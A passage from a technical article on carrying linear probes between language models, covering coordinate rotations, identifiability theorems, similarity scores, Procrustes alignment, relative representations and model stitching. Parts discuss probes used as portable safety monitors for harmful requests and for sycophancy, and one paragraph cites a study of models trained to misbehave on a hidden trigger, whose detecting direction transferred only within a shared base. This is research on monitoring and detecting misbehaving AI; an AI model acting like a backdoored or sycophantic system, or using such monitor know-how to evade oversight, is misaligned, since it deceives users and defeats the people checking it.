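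Two dimensions are enough to see the damage. Take the two numbers from the earlier Othello example, the disc (+1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and the turn (+1 for black, −1 for white). The probe w = (1, 0) reads the disc perfectly. Rotating the activations by 90 degrees turns (a, b) into (−b, a). In the last two columns of the table, "mine" stands for a reading of +1 and "yours" for −1.

| Disc | Player to move | Original activations | Rotated activations | Old probe after rotation | New probe (0, 1) |
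|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mine | black | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | yours | mine |
| mine | white | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | mine | mine |
| yours | black | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | yours | yours |
| yours | white | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | mine | yours |

After the rotation, the old probe reads the turn with its sign reversed. If the four cases are equally common, it classifies the disc correctly half the time, which is chance. A rotation of 180 degrees would have made it wrong every time. Retraining the probe gives the weights (0, 1), which equal wA⁻¹, and restores accuracy to 100%.

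### What the inner layers allow

Only the output matrix uses the final vector, so any invertible A works there. Inside the network, nonlinear steps rule out most changes of coordinates. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a simple exception, which is that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. The hidden units of a transformer's feed-forward step can be reordered this way, and even ten units have more than 3.6 million possible orders. They can't be rotated, though, because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero in each unit separately, and a rotation would mix the units before that happens.

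The residual stream has much more freedom, because the layers read from it with weight matrices and write to it by addition. Suppose we apply a rotation R to everything the network writes to the stream, including the initial token vectors, and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream to undo the rotation first. Each layer then computes exactly what it did before. The rotation has to be the same at every layer, since each layer adds to the vector it receives.

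Normalisation limits the choice further, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. Llama and Qwen models divide the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiply each entry by a learned factor. The neighbouring weight matrix can absorb those factors, and a rotation leaves the root mean square unchanged, so rotations are allowed. Stretching the stream in one direction would change the root mean square and therefore the function the network computes. Older designs such as GPT-2 also subtract the mean of the entries, but the matrices that write to the stream can absorb this step because it is linear.

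Training starts from random weights, so two separate runs need not end up with the same coordinates. The residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 4,096 numbers per position, but Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that streams of equal width can use different bases.

### What identical outputs prove

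A change of coordinates can leave the outputs alone. Roeder and colleagues asked about the converse, whether two networks with identical outputs can differ only by a change of coordinates. They studied models of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

where f(x) is the final activation vector for input x and g(y) is the vector for output y, in other words a row of U. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form.

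The proof is short. Let a second model, with f′ and g′, give the same probabilities as the first. For any two tokens a and b, take the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The normalising constants cancel, which leaves

(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x).

Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. If the activation vectors have M entries, we can take M pairs and stack the differences as the rows of two square matrices, L′ and L, so that L′f′(x) = Lf(x). If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = L′⁻¹Lf(x), and the matrix L′⁻¹L is the same for every input. The two representations are therefore equal up to an invertible linear map.

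The proof holds only if the differences between token vectors span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of about 1,000 entries. Othello-GPT can't meet it, because its vectors have 512 entries and its 60 tokens give at most 59 independent differences.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, extended the theorem to such cases and to models of different widths. They separate the part of the final vector that can affect the outputs from the rest. If two models have identical outputs, the parts that can affect those outputs must have the same number of dimensions and be related by a linear map. The rest can differ in any way, including nonlinearly. In Othello-GPT, the theorem constrains at most 59 of the 512 dimensions, so a probe on the final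 vector may depend on directions that the outputs do not constrain.

Marconato and colleagues also proved a result about linear probes that use a model's representation of a text to predict how the model would answer a question placed after it, such as whether the text is in English. If the directions involved lie within the part of the representation that affects the outputs, then either all models with the same outputs have such a probe or none do. The probe predicts the model's own answer, which is the truth about the text only if the model answers correctly.

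These theorems suggest why replications often succeed: a new linear probe can absorb an unknown linear map. However, the theorems require two models with the same vocabulary whose outputs agree exactly, and they cover only the final vector. Most probing, including the work on Othello-GPT, looks further in. Comparable results for intermediate layers are an open problem, according to Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

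### Nearly identical outputs

Separately trained networks never produce exactly the same outputs, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. Their proof counts outputs as nearly identical when the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is small. KL divergence is also the quantity that ordinary training reduces.

In their construction, the activation vectors form clusters, each pointing roughly towards the output vector of its most likely token. A second model has the same clusters in a different arrangement, and each output vector moves with its cluster. Every input still favours the same token, but the clusters have new neighbours, and for some arrangements no linear map can turn one model's activations into the other's. Lengthening all the output vectors then makes both models almost certain of their top token,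 so their disagreements about unlikely tokens barely affect the KL divergence between their outputs. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean correlation between the best-matching directions of the two models, where 1 means a perfect linear relation, never rose above 0.001.

Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and gave their final vectors only two dimensions. In one run the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The two models performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean correlation was only 0.55. This example is weaker than the theorem, because the models' outputs were not nearly identical, with a KL divergence of about 1.13.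 Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes, and in a separate experiment on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

Even a newly trained probe can fail on a network that was trained to copy another's outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, trained "teacher" networks on bird images, using labels for 33 classes and 33 visual attributes, such as the colour of the crest. They then trained "student" networks to copy the teachers' outputs. Students that minimised the KL divergence classified birds slightly better than their teachers, with an accuracy of 93% against 91%. But new linear probes for the attributes were right 92% of the time on the teachers and only 6% on these students, where guessing would give 3%. These students had learned to classify the birds without keeping the attributes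 in a linearly readable form.

Students trained to copy the teachers' logits had much higher probe accuracy, at 0.75 or 0.72 depending on the training objective. KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely classes, while the difference in logits counts every class equally. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small enough difference in logits guarantees a nearly linear relation between two representations. Their experiments used small final vectors, with 10 entries in the bird experiment, and included no language models.

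### The convergence hypothesis

Real networks might be more alike than the theorems require. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, images and text are like these shadows, and capable networks learn to represent the reality behind them.

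Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on many tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. And deep networks tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many alternatives that a large network could otherwise learn.

Huh and colleagues compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one treats as similar. The similarity of inputs i and j is the dot product f(xᵢ) · f(xⱼ), and the table of these products is called a kernel. For each input, they list the nearest neighbours in each network and measure what share of the two lists is the same. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike by this measure. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. Better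 language models matched the vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that is an average of 1.6 in common. Unrelated networks would share about 0.1 on a sample of 1,024 pairs, so the match is well above chance but still far from complete. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

Two networks can have identical kernels, and so a perfect similarity score, yet still need different probes, because rotating all of a network's activations changes their directions but leaves every dot product between them unchanged. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the hypothesis as convergence to the same representation "up to some transform". If the hypothesis is true, a simple conversion between two networks should exist, but someone would still have to find it before using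 one network's probe on the other.

Convergence is also weaker evidence for world models than the name suggests. Huh and colleagues prove it only for an idealised world in which every observation preserves all the information about an event. In that world, certain networks trained to tell which observations occur close together end up with the same kernel, whether the observations are images or text. The kernel records how much more often two events occur together than by chance. Barenholtz's word vectors capture similar associations, and two networks could converge simply because both have learned them.

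### How similarity scores mislead

The best-known similarity measure is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put one network's activations in a matrix X and the other's in Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean from each column. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and any rescaling that affects all directions equally. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which gives the mean correlation used by Nielsen and colleagues, ignores every invertible linear change.

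Neither score predicts how well a probe will do, as the two-number Othello network shows. In the table, the probe reads the disc, and "noise" is a random +1 or −1 unrelated to the position.

| First network | Second network | CKA | Mean CCA | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (disc, turn) | (−turn, disc) | 1.00 | 1.0 | chance | perfect |
| (disc, turn) | (disc, 10 × turn) | 0.71 | 1.0 | perfect | perfect |
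| (disc, 10 × turn) | (noise, 10 × turn) | 0.9999 | 0.5 | chance | chance |

The last row is the most troubling. The second network contains no information about the disc, but CKA is almost perfect because the turn accounts for nearly all the variation in both networks. A state variable that takes up a small share of the activations can vanish without much effect on the score. CCA does notice the loss, because it gives each direction equal weight, but it can't detect the rotation that breaks the old probe. Even a conversion fitted to two particular networks can match their activations closely and carry probes badly, as Alpman and Altun (2026) found in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*

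CKA can also be high between networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that its value for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of width to number of inputs. If both sets of activations are noise spread evenly over d directions, the expected CKA on n inputs is roughly d/(d + n). For d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, this is 0.8. Depth adds a second bias, as it does for probe scores, because researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers.

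Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the inputs of one network, so that its activations no longer correspond to the other's. They repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold, τ. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. This is the same form as Garg's normalised probe score, with chance similarity as the floor. When the reported score is the best over all layers, they also take the best over all layers in each shuffle.

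Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with captions. Before correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour measure stayed at about 0.85. The chance level of this measure depends on the number of neighbours rather than the width, so there was little bias to remove. They conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry. They name this weaker claim after Aristotle, Plato's student.

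The result matters for probes because a linear probe depends on the overall geometry. Two networks can give every input the same neighbours and still differ so much in overall arrangement that no linear map can convert one into the other. But the evidence comes from comparing vision models with language models, and the language models were BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, none newer than 2023. Two language models trained on similar text may well have more in common than a language model and a vision model do.

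Some critics object to the hypothesis itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation can't settle what a representation is about, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. For example, an internal state that responds to horses and to cows in poor light could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "a horse or a dimly lit cow" and always be right. The correlations are the same in both cases. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across text and other kinds of data but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this convergence as a probability distribution over events, and the critics reply that representations can't converge to a distribution because a distribution is not a representation.

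### Models with a common ancestor

A new language model often starts from the weights of an existing one. A developer trains a base model to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions or to reason at length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on the base model still works after this further training.

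Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate harmful requests from safe ones. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which both kinds contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Each probe read the residual stream at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens. He then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. These were the developer's instruction-tuned version and a distilled reasoning model, made by further training the base model on text written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

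He also measured how far the "safety direction" had turned. This direction runs from the average activation for safe prompts to the average for unsafe ones. The other figures in the table are AUROCs on kinds of prompt that were not in the probe's training data.

| Base model | Probe on base | Distilled: turn | Old probe | New probe | Instruction-tuned: turn | Old probe | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
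| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from the benchmark OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Comparing with the base model somewhat understates the old probe's loss, because the successors separate the two kinds of prompt more clearly. The old probe's AUROC was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a new probe on the same successor. With only 450 prompts, Tsatsos can't rule out slightly larger losses.

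The cosine explains why such a large turn costs so little. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size in activation space, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by their spread. A probe that points straight from one centre to the other has

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the probe points θ degrees away from that line, it sees the distance between the centres shrink to d′ cos θ, while the spread stays the same. Starting from an AUROC of 0.93, the formula gives:

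| Turn, θ | cos θ | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 17° | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 35° | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The cosine falls slowly at first, so a turn of 35 degrees leaves 82% of the separation. AUROC falls even more slowly, because most pairs of prompts were far enough apart to stay in the right order. At 90 degrees no separation remains, as in the Othello example.

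On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of their separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the cosine predicts. A probe responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so any part of the turn perpendicular to that vector would not affect its output. Tsatsos treats this pattern as exploratory because it rests on four models and does not appear consistently in the instruction-tuned models. He also built 38 other directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation turned them by similar amounts, so the turn was not specific to harmfulness.

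An old probe may not be ready to use on a new network even if its AUROC is stable, because AUROC measures only the order of the scores. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models. On the distilled models, the order held up but the scores shifted, so the same probes flagged 38% to 68% at the same threshold.

The probes most likely kept working because further training starts in the base model's coordinates. Rotating the whole residual stream would leave the training loss unchanged, so nothing pushes gradient descent to do it. A turn of 35 degrees is small compared with the angle between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, which is nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle. By contrast, the student bird classifiers copied their teachers' outputs but did not inherit their final representations, and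 even new probes failed on the KL-trained students.

Tsatsos did not try his probes on unrelated models, but he cites a 2024 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They had trained models to misbehave when the input contained a trigger, and found a direction in the activations that detected it. The direction carried over between models with the same base but not between models with different bases. Even a common base does not guarantee that results carry over. Tsatsos also cites work by Kissane and colleagues on dictionaries of features learned from a base model's activations. For Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary described the chat version almost as well as one trained on the chat version itself, but for an early Gemma model it described the chat version poorly.

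## Carrying a probe from one model to another

Separately trained models don't share a starting point as Tsatsos's models did, so their activations have to be converted before a researcher can use a probe from one on the other. Labelled examples from the second model would make the conversion easy, but they would also be enough to train a new probe. The methods in this section instead use anchors, a fixed set of inputs that both models process. The anchors don't need labels, because the conversion depends only on how each model's activations for them are arranged.

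### Fitting a rotation

The simplest conversion is a rotation, and the standard way to find it is called orthogonal Procrustes. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the two models' activations for anchor xᵢ, after subtracting each model's average over all the anchors. Procrustes finds the matrix R that minimises

Σ ‖Raᵢ − bᵢ‖², with RᵀR = I.

The condition restricts R to rotations and reflections. These leave the length of every vector unchanged, so minimising the error is the same as maximising Σ bᵢ · Raᵢ, which has an exact solution. Singular value decomposition factors the sum M = Σ bᵢaᵢᵀ into USVᵀ, and dropping the scaling matrix S gives R = UVᵀ. A probe's weights w on the first model then become wRᵀ on the second.

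In the two-number Othello example, the four combinations of disc and turn can serve as anchors. Their average is zero in both networks, and M is the matrix with rows (0, −4) and (4, 0). This is four times a 90-degree rotation, so Procrustes recovers the rotation that made the old probe fail. Multiplying the old weights (1, 0) by Rᵀ gives (0, 1), the same weights as retraining with labels gave.

The method also works between models of different widths, but R then preserves lengths only within a shared subspace. The number of anchors limits the dimension of that subspace. With their average subtracted, 600 anchors span at most 599 dimensions of a residual stream that may have 4,096, and the transfer loses any part of the probe outside their span.

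### Describing each input by its angles to the anchors

Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoid fitting a map altogether. They replace an activation vector h(x) with its angles to the k anchors,

r(x) = [θ(h(x), h(x₁)), …, θ(h(x), h(xₖ))], where θ(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)).

The researcher trains the probe on these k angles rather than on the activations. To use it on a second model, they run the same anchors through that model, compute the angles there, and apply the probe unchanged. The two models can differ in width because the probe's input has one coordinate per anchor in both.

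A rotation preserves every angle, so the probe would carry over perfectly between the two rotated Othello networks. Stretching one direction can change angles. The activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 90 degrees apart, but if the second network represents the turn at ten times the size, they become (1, 10) and (1, −10), which are 169 degrees apart. Relative representations therefore assume that the two models differ by little more than a rotation and an overall change of scale, much as Procrustes does.

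Bakker and Louizos add a version that doesn't require researchers to decide which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another. They join the residual-stream vectors from every layer into one long vector, then measure the angles between it and the anchors' long vectors. In their tests, probes on a single well-chosen layer did about as well.

### Carrying probes by angles

Bakker and Louizos first checked that a conversion was necessary. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and number of layers, so a probe for one will run unchanged on the other. On multiple-choice questions, probes transferred this way had an average AUROC of 48.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is guessing. Individual results ranged from 19.6 to 69.5, and the probe that scored 19.6 mostly ranked the answers backwards. Probes on angles to 300 anchors averaged 94.0 for the same two models.

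They then tested all 30 ordered pairs of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each probe took the activations from just before the model answered and predicted which option was correct. The last column of the table gives the share of questions the models themselves answered correctly.

| Questions | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model | Models' own accuracy |
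|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, two options | 99.4 | 99.2 | 95.8% |
| MMLU, two options | 96.2 | 95.9 | 87.4% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 89.1 | 72.5 | 68.8% |
| SciQ, four options | 98.6 | 97.9 | 91.4% |
| MMLU, four options | 94.8 | 93.3 | 79.0% |
| TruthfulQA, four options | 84.1 | 73.5 | 55.1% |

SciQ contains school-level science questions, and the MMLU questions used here cover general knowledge. TruthfulQA collects questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

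The last column suggests that the probes with the best results may be detecting the answer a model is about to give, rather than which answer is correct. When a model answers 95.8% of questions correctly, the two are nearly always the same. Probes trained to predict a model's own choice transferred well, scoring between 98.3 and 99.9 on other models, with the source model picked by how well its probes did on the remaining models. A probe that detected only the coming answer would therefore do very well on SciQ and badly on TruthfulQA, and its score would follow the accuracy of the model it was tested on. Bakker and Louizos found that pattern over 36 combinations of model and question set, where the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the AUROC of probes transferred to it was 0.976.

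Most of the loss on two-option TruthfulQA comes from one model, Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly. Probes from the other five models averaged 46.4 on it. A probe trained on its own activations did well, so information about the right answer was present, but the other models' probes did not detect it. A test on different sizes of Llama gave a similar result. A probe from the 1-billion-parameter model scored 94.8 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 96.0 scored by the larger model's own probe. A probe from the larger model scored 50.5 on the smaller one, compared with 68.2 for the smaller model's own probe.

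Probes for other properties lost more in transfer than those on SciQ and MMLU. For unsafe replies, AUROC fell from 94.9 to 81.1 on one set of prompts and from 87.5 to 81.6 on another. For probes that predicted, after 128 tokens, whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, it fell from 81.8 to 75.2. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was not in the original group of models, the maths probe scored 52.4, close to chance. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 78.5, so the model does represent the property, and the failure was again one of transfer. GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, but Bakker and Louizos could not say whether this was the cause because the model differs from the others in too many ways.

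### Carrying probes by rotation

Alpman and Altun used Procrustes on six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, again with 30 ordered pairs. Their anchors were 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were unrelated to what the probes were meant to detect. They took activations at the last token of the prompt, 60% of the way through each network.

Their best probe was also the simplest. Its direction runs from the average activation of one class to the average of the other, w = μ₁ − μ₀, like the safety direction that Tsatsos measured. The table gives its AUROC, now on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 12 pairs among the Qwen and Gemma models. The share kept counts only the AUROC above 0.5, the score for guessing. For XSTest it is (0.970 − 0.5) / (0.976 − 0.5), or about 99%.

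| What the probe predicts | Trained on the same model | Carried from another | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (hh-rlhf) | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% |
| Harmful request (XSTest) | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% |
| Hard or easy maths problem | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| True or false answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% |

The 18 pairs that involve Llama or OLMo gave similar figures, from 94.4% to 99.0% for the first three tasks and 86.6% for TruthfulQA.

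Whether a request is harmful depends only on the request, so the label is the same for every model, but a sycophancy label depends on how each model responds. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with an opinion in the user's prompt. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, scored 0.82 on the model it was trained on and 0.62 on others. The mean-difference probe's score fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71. The test covered four models and only 32 distinct claims.

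Part of that drop comes from differences in the models' behaviour, not their coordinates. On average, any two models matched in whether they changed their answer on only 78% of prompts. To measure the effect, Alpman and Altun ran each probe on its own model's activations but scored it against the other model's behaviour. This involves no conversion, so any loss must come from the difference in behaviour. That loss accounted for 64% of the drop for logistic regression and 31% for the mean-difference probe. Even a perfect conversion would not have removed it, because the probe would still partly predict the behaviour of the model it came from.

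This need not contradict the near-perfect transfer of a model's chosen letter, which is also behaviour, because the two probes detect different things. The letter probe reads an answer the model has almost produced, using the activations that will produce it. The other probe is meant to detect signs of a tendency, and models may give in to the same prompt for different reasons or at different points.

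### Why a closer fit can carry a probe worse

A rotation is a restrictive map, and more flexible maps match the anchors better. Alpman and Altun tried ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large weights, kernel ridge regression, which fits a smooth nonlinear map, and a small neural network. They fitted each map on 20,000 anchors. The rotation in this table includes one overall scale factor, which makes the comparison of fits fairer and does not affect AUROC.

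| Map | R² on new anchors | Cosine with the second model's own probe | AUROC, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.871 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.875 |
| Neural network | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.852 |

Every flexible map fits the anchors better and carries the probes worse. The reason is easiest to see with ridge regression. Suppose that two networks are in fact identical, and that direction j has a total squared size of sⱼ² over the anchors. The fitted map should leave everything alone, but the penalty λ makes it multiply direction j by

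sⱼ² / (sⱼ² + λ).

With λ = 10, a direction of size 100 keeps 91% of its length and a direction of size 1 keeps 9%. A probe that weighted the two equally would end up pointing almost entirely along the larger one, 39 degrees from the correct direction. On real activations, the shrinkage improves the fit because the small directions contribute little to the total error and match poorly between models.

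A probe may depend on those directions. In Alpman and Altun's data, the top quarter of directions held 97.3% of the variation among the SQuAD sentences, but the other three quarters carried 19.6% of the TruthfulQA probe's squared weight and 39.6% of the maths probe's. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter, while a rotation treats all directions alike. The same weakness made CKA misleading in the last section, where a small state variable could vanish without affecting the score.

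The simplest probe, which uses only the difference between the class averages, transferred best because it does not amplify directions with little variation. A standard discriminant probe multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which amplifies these directions, and logistic regression does something similar. The amplified directions can help on the original model, but they line up badly with those of another model. On XSTest, the mean-difference probe scored 0.970 after transfer and logistic regression scored 0.911. On TruthfulQA, the probe settings that worked best within a model were not those that worked best across models, so tuning a probe on its own network can make it transfer less well.

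The differences in AUROC between maps are fairly small, around 0.02 for the linear ones, and much smaller than the differences in cosine. For the maths task, even the rotated probe had a cosine of only about 0.13 with the second model's own probe, yet it kept about 95% of the AUROC above guessing. The formula in the last section would predict a score close to guessing for such an angle, but it assumed round clouds of activations. When activations vary much more in some directions than in others, a probe can lose most of the distance between two classes and still separate them if the spread along its direction is also small.

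### Where the two papers disagree

Alpman and Altun also tested Bakker and Louizos's all-layer relative representations on their own models and tasks, where the method did far worse than originally reported. With logistic regression, it had a median AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.820 for a rotation. It kept only 52% of the above-chance AUROC, whereas in the original paper it had kept 85% to 99% on average, depending on the kind of task. With mean-difference probes, the median AUROC was 0.706, compared with 0.878 for a rotation. A faulty reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, since the same probes did well when trained and tested on the same model.

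The choice of anchors may account for much of the gap. Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from the training data for the task, so a probe about science questions described each question by its angles to other science questions. Alpman and Altun's comparison used the SQuAD sentences for both methods. Each of the probe's inputs in a relative representation is the angle to one anchor, and angles to unrelated sentences plausibly carry little information about, for instance, whether a request is harmful. Consistent with this, Bakker and Louizos found that probes for unsafe replies carried less well to a new set of conversations that lay further from the anchors.

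Rotations also depend on the anchors, though apparently less. When Alpman and Altun replaced the SQuAD sentences with unlabelled examples from the task, the average score over the four tasks rose by 0.02, and the TruthfulQA score rose from 0.806 to 0.857. Some of that TruthfulQA gain came from anchors that had the same template as the test questions.

Another possible cause is the joining of layers. Vectors in later layers are often much longer than in earlier ones, by amounts that differ between model designs, so a few layers can dominate the angles. However, rescaling every layer to the same length raised the median only from 0.712 to 0.735. The papers also used mostly different models, and on TruthfulQA one had the probe pick the correct letter while the other had it judge an answer. Neither result seems wrong, but the evidence for Procrustes is stronger when the only anchors are general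 text. With anchors from the task itself, it is still unclear which method is better.

### Stitching one model to another

A probe tests whether a converted vector can be read. Model stitching tests whether another network can go on computing with it. The researcher runs the first model up to some layer, converts the activations, and feeds them into the later layers of the second model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with pairs of small and large language models. They trained one map upwards, T↑(a) = P↑a + c↑, and one downwards, T↓(b) = P↓b + c↓, to minimise

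‖T↑(a) − b‖² + ‖T↓(b) − a‖² + α‖T↓(T↑(a)) − a‖² + α‖T↑(T↓(b)) − b‖².

Here a and b are the two models' activations for the same token. The last two terms push each map to undo the other. To use the small model's probe w on the large model, the researcher first converts the large model's activations into the small model's space, which is equivalent to using a new probe with weights wP↓ and a constant wc↓.

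The table shows the average loss in predicting the next token, where lower is better. "Small into large" means the computation starts in the small model and finishes in the large one.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

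When the small model comes first, the stitched GPT-2 pair performs almost exactly as well as the small model alone. The Gemma pair performs considerably worse in that direction, and the Pythia pair does worse than either of its models in both directions. The conversion itself loses little information. When Chen and colleagues converted the small Gemma model's activations into the large model's space and back, the small model's loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.53. Performance drops because the later layers of the large model cannot make full use of a vector that the small one produced, even in the right coordinates.

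Probes transferred more easily than computations. On eight classification tasks, a probe carried from the smaller Pythia model to the larger one was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger one. Vectors that make a model reply in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others when carried between the Gemma models. Using the maps to start training a dictionary of features on the larger Pythia model saved 30% to 50% of the computation. The models in each pair come from the same family, share training data and split text into tokens the same way, so the results provide little evidence about unrelated models.

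### A retrieval signal that works in another architecture

Stitching can work between quite different designs when the researcher knows which signal to move. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, hybrid language models from different developers. A few layers in these models use ordinary softmax attention, which can access every earlier token directly. The rest use linear attention, which needs less computation and compresses the earlier tokens into a state of fixed size. Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 use different forms of linear attention.

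Each prompt contained a small dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and a question about one of them. Zeng and colleagues found a group of linear-attention layers, which they call the Address block, whose output at the last token determines which entry the softmax layers look up. They tested this by inserting the output from a prompt about one word into a prompt about another. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the answer changed to match the first prompt 99% of the time.

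They then moved the signal between models, using linear maps fitted by ridge regression to paired activations. In a harder test, they replaced the second model's whole Address block with the first model's, with a conversion on either side.

| From → to | Inserted output, between models | Inserted output, within one model | Accuracy with block removed | Accuracy with the other model's block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
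| Qwen3.5-0.8B → Granite-1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 |
| Granite-1B → Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B → Granite-7B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Granite-7B → Qwen3.5-9B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

A linear map with enough freedom might have learned the task on its own, as a probe can. To rule this out, Zeng and colleagues ran one control that replaced the block with a linear map alone, and another that kept the borrowed block but switched off its attention. Neither control scored above 0.30, so the result depended on the borrowed block.

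The result in the last row is weak because Granite-7B spreads the job over two blocks with a softmax layer between them, while Qwen3.5-9B uses mainly one. Running Granite's two blocks in a row, without the softmax layer, recovered only part of the function. Qwen scored 0.75 in this test with its own block, because the team cut off its later layers to stop them from making up for the damage. Two models can thus hold information that can be converted from one to the other and still divide up the computation differently.

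These experiments show more than a transferred probe would, because the second model acts on the converted signal. They also show that ridge regression is good enough to convert some signals. But the signal here only points to one of eight dictionary entries in an artificial task, which is much simpler than a description of an environment.

### Direct tests on world state

The probes in the two largest studies concern truth, safety, difficulty and correctness, and none reads the state of a board or a position in space. A few studies come closer to world models, but most of them compare representations without carrying a probe from one model to another.

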